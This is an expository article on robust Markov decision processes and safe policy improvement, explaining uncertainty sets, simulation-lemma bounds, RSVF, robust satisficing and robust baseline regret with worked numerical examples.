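# Robust Markov decision processes and safe policy improvement when the true model lies outside the uncertainty set

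## Markov decision processes, uncertainty sets and baseline policies

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves, partly at random, to a next state. The model dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as restocking inventory. A planner using the model needs the probability of every move, and in practice has to estimate these probabilities from records. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that performs very well under the estimated probabilities may perform badly in the real system.

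Robust Markov decision processes and safe policy improvement aim to guarantee that the recommended policy's expected return will stay above a stated floor, or will be no worse than the current policy's. The proofs assume that the true probabilities lie inside a set of plausible ones, or make a similar assumption about how the data were generated. If that assumption is false, the proofs no longer support the guarantee, and it can be false in several ways that no confidence level accounts for.

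### States, actions and returns

A finite Markov decision process consists of S states, A actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each move from state s to state s′ under action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) for that move, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the chances of the next move depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each state. Its expected return R(π, P) is the average, over the randomness of the moves, of

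r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the subscripts count steps and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function v(s) is the expected return from a start in state s.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, uses a three-state example that serves well here with small changes. From the state *start* the decision maker chooses between two actions, *old* and *new*. Either one leads to the state *good* or the state *bad*. Both of those lead straight back to *start*, and the only reward is 1 point on leaving *good*. If the chosen action reaches *good* with probability q, then

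v(good) = 1 + γ v(start)

v(bad) = γ v(start)

v(start) = γ [q v(good) + (1 − q) v(bad)]

and substitution gives v(start) = γq / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 that is about 4.74q, so everything hangs on q.

Suppose a company has played *old* 1,000 times and reached *good* 700 times, and has tried *new* 100 times and reached *good* 80 times. The observed frequencies, 0.7 and 0.8, make up the nominal model, which is the single best estimate of the true model (the probabilities that will govern the environment when the policy runs). On the nominal model, *old* is worth 3.32 and *new* is worth 3.79, so a planner who trusts the estimate switches to *new*. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described this habit of treating the estimate as the truth and warned that the resulting policy can be quite sensitive to errors in the probabilities.

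### From counts to an uncertainty set

The 100 trials of *new* are compatible with many values of q. An uncertainty set (many sources call it an ambiguity set) is the collection of models that a method treats as possible. A common recipe draws a ball around the nominal model. For each state and action, the ball holds every distribution over next states whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most

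√( (2/n) · log( SA·2^S / δ ) )

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum, over next states, of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 to 2, and moving an amount m of probability from one next state to another gives a distribution at L1 distance 2m from the original. In the formula, n is the number of times that action appears in that state in the data, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The natural logarithm is written log, and δ is the accepted risk of error, such as 0.05.

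Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, derive this radius from a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average of random draws is likely to be from its expectation. The inequality, due to Weissman and colleagues, bounds the probability of an L1 error of ε or more by (2^S − 2)·exp(−nε²/2). The 2^S term arises because an L1 error of ε means an error of ε/2 in the probability of landing in some group of next states, and S states form 2^S groups. When ε equals the radius, the bound is below δ/(SA). There are SA state-action pairs, so the probability that at least one ball misses the true distribution is at most δ.

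In the example S = 3 and A = 2. With δ = 0.05 the radius is 0.371 for *new* and 0.117 for *old*, which has ten times the data. We assume the company is certain of the moves back to *start*, so those need no ball. The set therefore allows q to be as low as 0.615 for *new* and 0.641 for *old*.

These balls are wide, and with three trials or fewer the radius exceeds 2, so the ball excludes nothing. The 2^S also means that large problems need much more data, because n for each pair has to grow roughly in proportion to S to hold the radius steady, and the number of pairs grows with S too. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, therefore put the data requirement at about the square of the number of states and consider such sets too conservative to be practical.

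The probability 1 − δ usually has a frequentist interpretation, in which the true model is fixed and the dataset is random. If the company could collect its records repeatedly and build an uncertainty set each time, at least 95% of those sets would contain the true model. Containment is the condition that the true model belongs to the set, and coverage is the probability, over repeated datasets, that containment holds. The 95% therefore describes the procedure, not the probability that the one set in hand contains the true model. It also does not describe how returns vary after deployment. The floor applies to the expected return, so a single run can fall below it even when the guarantee holds.

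Petrik and Russell also build Bayesian sets, which treat the dataset as fixed and the true model as random, with a probability distribution that combines the data with prior beliefs. With an informative prior, a 95% Bayesian set can be much smaller, but the 95% then depends on the prior's accuracy.

The calculation relies on the strong assumption that each recorded next state is drawn from the true transition probabilities. Petrik and Russell call this the only assumption they make about the dataset, and they assume nothing about which policy generated it.

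### Planning against the worst model

Given an uncertainty set 𝒫, the robust problem is

maximize over policies π the minimum over models P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The inner minimum is the policy's robust value, which is its lowest expected return under any model in the set. In the example, the worst model moves as much probability from *good* to *bad* as the ball allows, giving *new* a robust value of 2.91 and *old* 3.04. The robust planner stays with *old*, although *new* has the better record, because 100 trials are too few to rule out a probability of *good* well below 0.8.

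For larger problems one computes the answer by repeating the robust Bellman update, which revises the value of every state from the current values of its successors:

v(s) ← max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the ball for one state and action, and the sum runs over next states. Without the "min", this is the ordinary Bellman update for a process with known probabilities. Each sweep over the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge.

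The update takes the minimum separately for every state and action, which is valid only if the uncertainty set allows these choices to be made independently. A set is rectangular when it is a product of separate pieces, so choosing a distribution from one piece does not restrict the choice from any other. The worst case can be viewed as the choice of an opponent who picks the model after seeing the policy. With a rectangular set, the opponent's problem splits into small independent problems, as the planner's does, and finding the worst model for a fixed policy becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which the opponent's actions are transition probabilities.

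Without rectangularity, even that step can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses a road map with one rewarding town. The opponent controls how a traveler moves around the map and tries to make visits to that town as rare as possible, subject to a constraint that links the towns' probabilities. The opponent can push the return down to a certain value if and only if the map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, and no fast general method is known.

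Rectangularity can make the robust value too pessimistic, as a variant of the example shows. Suppose the company knows that *new* reaches *good* with probability p and *old* with probability 1 − p, where the same unknown p, anywhere from 0 to 1, links the two actions. Tossing a fair coin between them then reaches *good* half the time whatever p is, which guarantees 2.37. If an opponent may choose the probability separately for each action, both can fail at once, and the robust value drops to zero. The resulting product set still contains every model in the linked set, but it adds combinations that cannot occur. A weaker form of rectangularity, which keeps the states separate but lets the actions within a state share a parameter, recovers the 2.37 but sometimes requires randomized policies.

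Satia and Lave studied uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. The modern theory comes from Iyengar (2005), the journal version of the earlier report, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both built uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that planning over them takes little more computation than ordinary planning. Iyengar stressed the role of rectangularity and acknowledged that the assumption "is not always appropriate", particularly when the horizon is infinite, though its effects are not serious if the planner is restricted to policies that do not change over time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010, journal version 2013), by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, added the state-by-state form of rectangularity and made the statistical link explicit. If a region contains the unknown parameters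 with probability 1 − β, the policy that maximizes worst-case performance over it achieves at least that worst-case value with confidence at least 1 − β.

A planner can also optimize that confidence statement directly, as Delage and Mannor proposed in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010). Their percentile criterion selects the policy with the largest y such that the policy's expected return is at least y with probability 1 − δ over the uncertain parameters. Robust planning over a set with coverage 1 − δ also gives such a lower bound, but it is usually lower than necessary because, as Petrik and Russell point out, a confidence region gives bounds that hold for every policy at once, and the planner will deploy only one.

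### Baselines and three families of methods

A company that already has a baseline policy, here "always play *old*", may care more about whether switching would make things worse than about a floor on return. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true return is at least as high as the baseline's. Safe policy improvement means producing such a policy with a stated probability, sometimes allowing its return to fall short of the baseline's by a stated tolerance.

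A policy can meet its promised lower bound and still earn less than the baseline. Suppose the true q is 0.7 for *old* and 0.65 for *new*, both inside the set. A company that switches to *new* earns 3.08. This is above the floor of 2.91, so there is no bound failure (a deployed policy earning less than its promised lower bound). But the baseline would have earned 3.32, so the switch causes a baseline loss of 0.24.

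Three families of methods make promises of one sort or the other.

- Robust planning builds an uncertainty set and optimizes the worst case over it. Some versions optimize the worst-case return, others the worst-case difference from the baseline.
- High-confidence off-policy improvement builds no transition model. It reweights logged episodes to estimate what a candidate policy would have earned, and releases the candidate only if a statistical lower bound on that figure is high enough. "Off-policy" means that a different policy produced the log. In place of containment it needs the episodes to be independent draws from the process that the new policy will face, with correct records of how likely the old policy was to take each action.
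- Baseline bootstrapping plans on the nominal model where data are plentiful and copies the baseline where they are scarce.

### How a set can miss the true model

The confidence level 1 − δ accounts for only one reason the true model might fall outside the uncertainty set, an unlucky sample, and it tends to be conservative. If the true q for *new* were 0.6, just outside the ball, 80 or more successes in 100 trials would occur in about 2 of every 100,000 datasets, far less often than the 5% that δ permits.

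- The radius may be too small. Because the honest balls are so wide, there is a standing temptation to shrink them. Petrik and Russell derive a smaller radius with S²A in place of SA·2^S, which is valid if the value function rises or falls steadily along a known ordering of the states, and they use it in comparisons even where nothing assures that condition. With 100 states, two actions and δ = 0.05 it is about two and a half times smaller. Other methods set some radii to zero for convenience, or guess a range for a physical quantity such as friction.
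- The true model may change after the data end, which is drift. If q for *new* was 0.8 during the trials and has since fallen to 0.55, the set describes an environment that no longer exists. More old records make this worse, since the ball tightens around 0.8.
- A hidden variable may have influenced both the logged actions and their results. Say *new* succeeds 80% of the time in fine weather and 40% in foul, half the days are fine, and the staff tried it only on fine days without recording the weather. A policy that always plays *new* succeeds 60% of the time. That lies outside the set, and again extra data of the same kind only add confidence in the wrong number.
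- The model class may have the wrong form. If *new* works less well each time the company plays it in a row, no fixed q is correct, and a ball of any radius around 0.8 contains only models with a fixed q. The same trouble arises in large problems, where planners replace the table of probabilities with a formula that has a few adjustable parameters. Realizability is the assumption that the chosen class includes the truth. When it fails, the error is one of misspecification, which no amount of further data of the same kind removes.

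## What the guarantee says when the true model is outside the set

### From containment to a lower bound

The proof behind robust planning takes one line. Write P* for the true model and 𝒫 for the uncertainty set. A policy's robust value is a minimum over 𝒫, so if P* belongs to 𝒫,

min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ≤ R(π, P*).

This bound holds for any uncertainty set and any policy. It has to cover every policy because the planner chooses one after seeing the data, and a bound that held only for a policy fixed in advance would not cover that choice.

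Statistics enters the guarantee only through the probability that the uncertainty set contains the true model. With 95% coverage, the inequality holds for all policies at once in at least 95% of datasets. Petrik and Russell's proof counts the bound as certain when the set contains the true model and as false when it does not. The bound may well hold for many datasets in the second case, but the proof does not show whether it does.

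Guarantees published in 2025 still depend on the uncertainty set containing the true model. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that samples possible futures from an approximate simulator, and they prove that it can come arbitrarily close to the best robust value. They assume that the simulator's probabilities are within a known distance of the true ones at every state and action, which makes that value a lower bound on the true return. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) covers problems whose states consist of several variables with separate transition probabilities. Its theorem gives a lower bound that holds in every state with probability 1 − β, the assumed probability that the set contains the true model.

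### How much the floor can fall

Suppose the true model P* is outside the set but close to it. Its L1 distance from the set is the smallest number d for which the set contains a model P′ whose next-state probabilities are within d of the true ones at every state and action. Because P′ is in the set, the policy's return under P′ is at least the robust value. We then need to bound how much the policy's return can change between P′ and P*.

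Let v′ and v* be the policy's value functions under the two models. Suppose that rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax and depend only on the current state and action. The immediate rewards then cancel, and

v*(s) − v′(s) = γ Σ p*(x) [v*(x) − v′(x)] + γ Σ [p*(x) − p′(x)] v′(x)

where the sums run over next states x. The first sum is an average of the gaps at the next state, so its size is at most Δ, the largest gap at any state. The second sum is the cost of one step's error. An L1 error of d moves d/2 of probability, and the most harmful move takes it from the best next state to the worst, so this sum is at most d/2 times the range of v′. Values lie between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), which makes the range at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). Therefore

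Δ ≤ γΔ + γ·d·Rmax / (1 − γ), and so Δ ≤ γ·d·Rmax / (1 − γ)².

The policy's true return is at least its robust value minus this amount. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the largest loss a single wrong transition can cause, and the other arises because the error can recur at every step.

A guarantee of improvement over the baseline can be wrong by 2Δ. If the planner computes both returns from the model, it may overestimate the new policy's return by Δ and underestimate the baseline's by Δ. A company that has measured its baseline's return directly faces only the error in the new policy's return.

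The table gives the bound for d = 0.02 and Rmax = 1. In a state with two possible successors, an L1 distance of 0.02 means that the probability of each is wrong by one percentage point.

| γ | Highest possible return | Bound, rewards from −1 to 1 | Bound, rewards from 0 to 1 | Lobel and Parr's bound, rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.19 |
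| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 99 | 49.7 |

With non-negative rewards the range of values is half as large, which halves the bound. The last column comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. "Simulation lemma" is the usual name for the result just derived. Its proof charges for a fresh error of d at every step, so over a long horizon it ends up charging for more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap, the share of probability on which the two models still agree after t steps, and show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − d/2 of it. For rewards between 0 and Rmax that gives

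Rmax · [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d/2)) ]

and no smaller bound is valid in general. The worst case is very simple. In one model a machine pays 1 point per step forever. In the other it has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. With γ = 0.95 the machine is worth 20 points in the first model and 16.8 in the second. If a company has never seen the breakdown and its set leaves it out, the promised floor can be too high by 3.2 points.

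Errors that the system recovers from reduce the return much less. In the three-state example, suppose *new* now reaches *good* with probability 0.55, although the lowest probability in the set is 0.615. The distance d is about 0.13. The simulation lemma limits the shortfall to 5.8, and Lobel and Parr's bound limits it to 3.7. Both limits exceed the guaranteed floor of 2.91, so neither rules out a return of zero. The actual shortfall is 0.31, because *good* and *bad* both lead straight back to *start* and reaching the wrong one loses only a single point. The general bounds are so much larger because they allow for a mistake that loses all future reward.

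Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, derive the corresponding one-step result. Planning against an L1 ball of radius ψ lowers the expected next value by at most ψ/2 times the span of the value function (its highest value minus its lowest). *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states the simulation lemma with errors weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action, so errors in rarely visited states and actions have little effect.

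None of this restores the guarantee, because nobody knows d. A company that could bound d would add that bound to every radius, so that the uncertainty set contained the true model again, and this would lower the robust value by at most Δ. The formula is useful as a sensitivity check on how bad a suspected error of a given size could be.

### Bound failure and baseline loss

The true model can lie outside the set without causing harm. Suppose a company faces a one-step decision with two outcomes, where success pays 10 and failure pays nothing. The estimated probability of success under a new policy is 0.80 and the L1 radius is 0.10, so the set allows probabilities from 0.75 to 0.85 and the robust value is 7.5. The company knows that its baseline earns 7.2, so it switches, because the new policy earns more even under the worst model in the set.

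| True probability of success | New policy earns | Against the floor of 7.5 | Against the baseline's 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.0 | above by 1.5 | gain of 1.8 |
| 0.73 | 7.3 | bound failure, short by 0.2 | gain of 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | bound failure, short by 0.5 | baseline loss of 0.2 |

All three probabilities are outside the set, and 0.90 and 0.70 are equally far from it, at an L1 distance of 0.10, but they give opposite results. The distance limits how large the damage can be, but whether there is any damage depends on the direction of the error.

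At 0.73, the company's return is below the floor it promised but still higher than it would have been under the baseline. The 0.3-point gap between the floor and the baseline's return makes up for an error of up to 0.03 in the probability beyond the edge of the set. So with the same set and the same error, a company with a weak baseline can still gain from switching, while one that switched for a tiny promised gain can end up worse off.

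In this example the floor is above the baseline's return, so whenever a policy does worse than the baseline, the bound also fails. That isn't true in general. The earlier switch from *old* to *new* did worse than the baseline, but the floor still held.

### Why containment is more than the proof needs

Petrik and Russell turned the harmlessness of some errors into a method. Their starting point is a weaker condition that is enough for the floor to hold. Take a policy π and its robust value function v̂, computed from the uncertainty set. The floor holds in every state if, for each state s and the action a that π takes there,

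min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(x) v̂(x) ≤ Σ p*(x) v̂(x).

The condition requires the worst-case expected value of v̂ at the next state, over the models in the set, to be no higher than its expected value under the true model. Let g be the largest amount by which v̂ exceeds the true value function v* at any state. At the state where this happens, the condition implies that v̂ is at most the reward plus γ times the true expected value of v̂ at the next state. That expected value exceeds the true expected value of v* by at most g. So g ≤ γg, and since γ is below 1, g cannot be positive, which means v̂ never exceeds v*.

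If the set contains the true model, the condition holds, because the minimum over the set is no higher than the value for any member. The condition can also hold when the true model is outside the set. In the one-step example, v̂ is 10 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition requires only that the true probability of success be at least 0.75, with no upper limit. With more than two next states, the true distribution can differ from those in the set in even more ways, provided its average of v̂ is not below the set's minimum.

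In the frequentist reading, it is hard to check the condition for v̂ alone, without requiring the set to contain the true model. The planner computes v̂ from the same data that determine the set, so an unlucky sample distorts both. A confidence region avoids this problem by securing the inequality for every value function at once, which is why it has to be so large. A Bayesian planner treats the data as fixed, so it can take a candidate v̂ and assess how probable the inequality is for that function under the posterior (the distribution over models given the data and the prior).

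The right set and the value function depend on each other. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), gets around this circularity by trial.

1. Start a list with one guess at the value function.
2. For each state and action, and each function v on the list, draw transition probabilities from the posterior (1,000 draws in the experiments) and compute the expected next value Σ p(x) v(x) for each draw. Find the level that all but a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws reach.
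3. For each state and action, build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every v on the list, at least one distribution whose expected next value is no higher than that level. The ball's center is free to move away from the nominal model.
4. Solve the robust problem with these balls, which gives a policy and a new value function v̂.
5. Test whether the balls are also pessimistic enough for v̂. If they are, stop and report the robust value as the floor. If not, add v̂ to the list and go back to step 2.

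If the procedure stops, the reported floor holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Petrik and Russell do not prove that it always stops, so after a set number of rounds they switch to ordinary Bayesian sets for the states and actions that still fail the test.

With a single function on the list, the smallest ball in step 3 has radius zero, so the set contains only one distribution. That distribution will almost never be the true one, so the set's coverage is practically zero. The floor still holds with 95% probability because the distribution is chosen to be pessimistic enough.

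The experiments compare RSVF with the wide balls described earlier, which Petrik and Russell call Hoeffding sets, and with Bayesian sets that, unlike RSVF's, are designed to contain the true model. The first test has one state, one action and five possible next states worth 1 to 5 points. For each sample size, the researchers simulated 200 datasets and counted how often the 95% floor was above the true return. This happened about 5% of the time for RSVF, which is the error rate the guarantee allows, and 0% of the time for the Hoeffding and Bayesian sets. RSVF's floors were also closer to the true return than theirs. Planning on the nominal model gave the closest estimates but no meaningful safety.

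The advantage in calibration disappeared in complete decision processes. Petrik and Russell used RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent must swim against a current to reach the larger reward, and a pest control model with 20 population levels and a choice of whether to treat. RSVF still gave tighter floors than the confidence regions. But every robust method, including RSVF, had a violation rate of 0%, and Petrik and Russell conclude that their own method is still too conservative. One likely reason is that RSVF, like the confidence regions, divides the permitted error δ among all pairs of states and actions, which treats a single bad estimate anywhere as enough to invalidate the floor.

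This 0% is little evidence of robustness to a wrong model. The researchers scored the policies on the same fixed process that generated the simulated data, so there was no drift and no hidden variable. The zeros measure the margin the methods leave for sampling error. That margin may also absorb some other error, but no one chose its size for that purpose.

In a less radical follow-up, Russel and colleagues kept containment but changed the shape of the ball. They gave more weight to errors in next states whose values are far from the middle of the range, which makes the ball narrow in the directions that affect the return and wide in the others. In RiverSwim, with 100 samples for each state and action and 95% confidence, the weights raised the guaranteed return of the Bayesian L1 sets from 2,278 to 21,591. For frequentist L1 sets, the gain was small, from 490 to 655.

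### When the prior is wrong

RSVF does not require its uncertainty set to contain the true model, but its 95% guarantee depends on the prior, as with any Bayesian set. In the one-state tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the prior, so the prior was correct by design.

If the prior is wrong, the theorem still holds as a statement about belief, but the true return can fall below the 95% floor far more than 5% of the time. Suppose the earlier policy, which pays 10 for success, has a true success probability of 0.70 and so earns 7.0 on average. An analyst starts with a prior equivalent to 100 trials, 90 of them successful, and adds ten new trials. Even if all ten fail, the floor is still about 7.5, so it is too high for every possible outcome of the new trials.

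More data would eventually outweigh that prior, because the prior gives some probability to every success rate. A prior that rules out the truth is worse, because more data cannot correct it. The pest-control test used an exponential growth model as its prior. If a real population grew according to some other law, the estimate would only settle on the best-fitting exponential as observations accumulated. Shazman and colleagues describe an earlier planner, by Sharma and others (2019), that hedges against errors in the prior, but they point out that it still assumes a particular parametric form for the transition probabilities.

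A Hoeffding ball may be wide enough to cover a modest amount of drift by accident. RSVF removes as much of this excess width as it can, which is useful when sampling error is the only concern but leaves less room for other errors, such as drift.

### Fixing a target instead of a set

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, argue that a robust planner may do badly, possibly disastrously, when the true model is outside the set, so they drop the set. The user names a target return τ, and the planner looks for a policy that meets the target under the nominal model and loses as little as possible as the true model moves away from the nominal one. The general idea comes from *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023), which applied it to portfolio choice and to stocking a network of warehouses.

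The method describes a policy by its discounted visits u(s, a), which is how often it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The return is then the sum of r(s, a)·u(s, a). A planner cannot choose the visits freely, because a policy can only visit a state as often as the transitions deliver it there. Under a model P, the visits to s can be at most

supply(s, P) = (probability of starting in s) + γ Σ P(s′, a, s) u(s′, a)

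where the sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. An ordinary planner imposes this limit for the nominal model P̂ only. Ruan and colleagues impose a softened version for every possible model:

(visits to s) − supply(s, P) ≤ k(s) · ‖P − P̂‖

The return computed from u must also be at least τ, and the objective is to minimize the sum of the k(s). At the nominal model the right-hand side is zero, so the policy meets the target there. Under other models, u may include some visits that the transitions do not produce, up to a limit that grows with the distance from the nominal model.

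These constraints limit missing visits, and a limit on the return takes one more step. With non-negative rewards, each missing visit to s is worth at most v*(s), the policy's true value from s onward. So

R(π, P*) ≥ τ − ‖P* − P̂‖ · Σ k(s) v*(s).

Under satisficing, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the distance between the true and nominal models, however large that distance is. The simulation lemma already gives a proportional bound for any policy, including a robust one, but satisficing searches for a policy with a small constant of proportionality.

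In the one-step example, the company could set a target of 7.5 and choose by lottery between the new policy and the baseline. Choosing the new policy 37.5% of the time meets the target exactly under the estimate of 0.80, and no lottery that meets the target is less exposed to error in that estimate. If the true probability is 0.70, the company earns 7.125, which is 0.075 less than the baseline, whereas a full switch would have lost 0.2. If the true probability is 0.90, it earns 7.875 instead of the 9.0 from a full switch.

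The main drawback is that the method no longer guarantees a fixed minimum return. The policy is sure to reach the target only if the nominal model is exactly right, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the target even when the true model is inside the set that a robust planner would have used. The method also provides no confidence level, such as 95%. The user has to choose the target, τ. If τ is above the best nominal return, the problem has no solution, and if it equals that return, the method gives the ordinary nominal policy with no added protection.

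Computation time was also an obstacle. For problems with 17 states and 17 actions, the commercial solver Gurobi took about 552 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for a robust problem of the same size. The researchers' own algorithms reduced the 552 seconds to between 3 and 9.

In one experiment on RiverSwim, Ruan and colleagues gave each method the true model, then tested the resulting policies on 1,000 contaminated versions of it. With the target at 80% of the best nominal return, satisficing predicted a return of 46.9, and the median return was 6.1 higher. A robust planner with a radius of 0.6 predicted 27.2, and its median return was 27.0 higher. This supports the researchers' claim that satisficing gives more realistic predictions. But the benefit here was mostly in prediction, because adding these differences to the predictions gives similar median returns, 53.0 for satisficing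 and 54.2 for the robust planner. In a separate comparison, with policies computed from limited samples, satisficing did better than the alternatives in most cases, both on average and in the lower percentiles.

A penalty can also be combined with a set. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker who has a set of models and suspects that none of them is correct. Their criterion scores a choice by

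V = min over all models P of [ expected utility under P + c(P) ]

where the penalty c(P) is zero inside the set and positive outside it. The proof of containment carries over almost unchanged. Since V is a minimum over all models, the expected utility under the true model is at least V − c(P*), wherever P* is. Robust planning corresponds to an infinite penalty outside the set, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a person who plans that way "misspecification neutral", meaning that such a person gives no weight to the possibility that the whole set is wrong. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) brings penalties into sequential problems, with an opponent who may pick any transition probabilities at each step but pays for straying from the nominal ones.

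The drawback is that the floor can start lower, because V can never exceed the robust value. In the one-step example, a penalty of 5 points per unit of L1 distance from the set gives a V of 7.5, and the floor falls by 5 points per unit, which matches the loss bound for this problem. With a penalty of 4, the floor falls more slowly, but the minimum moves to certain failure, 1.5 units from the set, and V drops to 6.0. That is below the baseline's 7.2, so a company that relied on V would not switch.

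One can also fix the floor and solve for the distance. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does this for repeated one-step choices. One of its two rules selects the action with the largest critical radius, which is the largest disturbance under which the action still meets the target. The new policy meets a target of 7.2 as long as its probability of success falls no further than from 0.80 to 0.72, so its critical radius is 0.16 in L1 distance. If the estimate came from 100 trials, a drop of 0.08 is two standard errors, and sampling error alone would produce an overestimate that large in roughly one dataset in forty. The trials can't be used to estimate how often drift or a hidden variable would produce an equally large overestimate.

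## Robust baseline regret: an algorithm that ignores error in the baseline's model

A company that wants to replace its baseline policy safely has to allow for errors in its estimates of both policies. The usual test accepts the new policy only if its lowest return over the uncertainty set is at least as large as the baseline's highest. When the set contains the true model, a policy that passes cannot do worse than the baseline. But the test is so strict that, if the set is wide, even the baseline would fail when compared with itself, because its lowest return is below its highest.

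Petrik and colleagues proposed comparing the two policies under the same model. With π_B for the baseline, their problem is

maximize over policies π the minimum over models P in 𝒫 of [ R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ].

The chosen policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline is never negative, because the planner can always choose the baseline, whose improvement is zero. If the set contains the true model, the true improvement is at least this worst-case value, so the chosen policy is safe. "Robust baseline regret" is the same difference with its sign reversed, which measures how far the new policy falls short of the baseline in the worst case.

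### Errors that the two policies share

A two-step problem from the 2016 paper shows what the change achieves. In the first state, the baseline takes an action with a reward of 0, while a better policy takes one with a reward of 1. Both actions lead to the same second state, where the policies act alike and receive 10 or −10, depending on which model is true. The better policy's total return is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10.

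The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the better policy, although that policy earns exactly 1 point more under either model. The test evaluates the new policy under one model and the baseline under another, but only one model can be true. The shared-model objective subtracts the baseline's return from the new policy's under each model before taking the minimum, so the uncertain 10 points cancel, leaving a guaranteed improvement of 1.

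The error cancels completely here because both policies are certain to reach the second state. If the new policy reached it only 80% of the time and otherwise earned nothing further, it would return 9 or −7. Its advantage over the baseline would then be −1 or 3, so improvement would no longer be guaranteed.

The shared-model objective also lets a planner depart from the baseline in states where the data support a change and follow it in the rest. Under the usual test, the planner either adopts the new policy everywhere or keeps the baseline everywhere.

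### When only a coin toss guarantees an improvement

If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, ordinary robust planning never requires a randomized policy, but robust baseline regret sometimes does, as another example from the paper shows. In the first state, the planner chooses between two actions. Under model 1, the first action leads to another state, where the planner can collect either 2 or 3 points. Under model 2, the first action gives 1 point and ends the process. The second action always gives 2 points. Rewards are not discounted.

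The baseline takes the first action and then, if it can choose between 2 and 3 points, collects 2. It returns 2 under model 1 and 1 under model 2. Any sensible replacement collects the 3 points, so the only remaining choice is which action to take in the first state.

| Choice in the first state | Improvement under model 1 | Improvement under model 2 | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
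| Second action | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each action improves on the baseline under one model and only equals it under the other. Tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected improvement of half a point under either model. An ordinary robust planner would take the second action, which has the highest robust value, 2. This value only equals the baseline's best case, so a test that requires a strict improvement returns the baseline.

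### A loss bound and a hardness result

The policy that solves the shared-model problem is safe when the set contains the true model, but it may still fall well short of the best possible policy. Petrik and colleagues prove that its loss, compared with the optimal policy π* for the true model, is at most the smaller of two quantities. One is the baseline's own loss. The other is

2γRmax / (1 − γ)² · [ ē(π*) + ē(π_B) ]

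where ē(π) is the average radius of the balls for the states and actions that π visits, with later visits counting for less. The corresponding bound for planning on the nominal model has the single largest radius in place of the bracket.

Petrik and colleagues consider their bound the stronger of the two because it uses averages. It is stronger when the large errors lie in states that neither π* nor the baseline visits much, but when all the radii are equal, the bracket is twice the largest radius and their bound is weaker. Their bound is also loose. With γ = 0.95, Rmax = 1 and average radii of 0.02, it allows a loss of 30.4 points, although no two policies can differ by more than 40. Because the paper proves an identical bound for the usual test, the benefit of the new objective is visible only in the two-step example.

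The more serious difficulty is computation. For a single policy and a rectangular set, finding the worst model is an ordinary planning problem. For the difference between two policies' returns, the same model has to lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, but changing a transition that both policies use may lower both. Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even when the new policy is fixed and only the worst model is unknown.

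Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) say in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the 2016 proof works only under a restrictive condition on the policies. They give a proof that doesn't need this condition, in which they turn a logical formula into a pair of policies. The opponent assigns true or false to many separate copies of each variable. One policy checks whether every clause of the formula is true, and the other checks whether the copies of a randomly chosen variable agree. The payoffs are set so that passing either check widens the gap between the policies, and the gap reaches its maximum only if the formula has a solution.

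Cycles add another complication, because a planner who checks only the extreme models can miss the worst case. In one of Engelen and colleagues' examples, both policies face the same transition with unknown probability x, but only one can return and try again. The difference in their returns is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest near x = 0.54.

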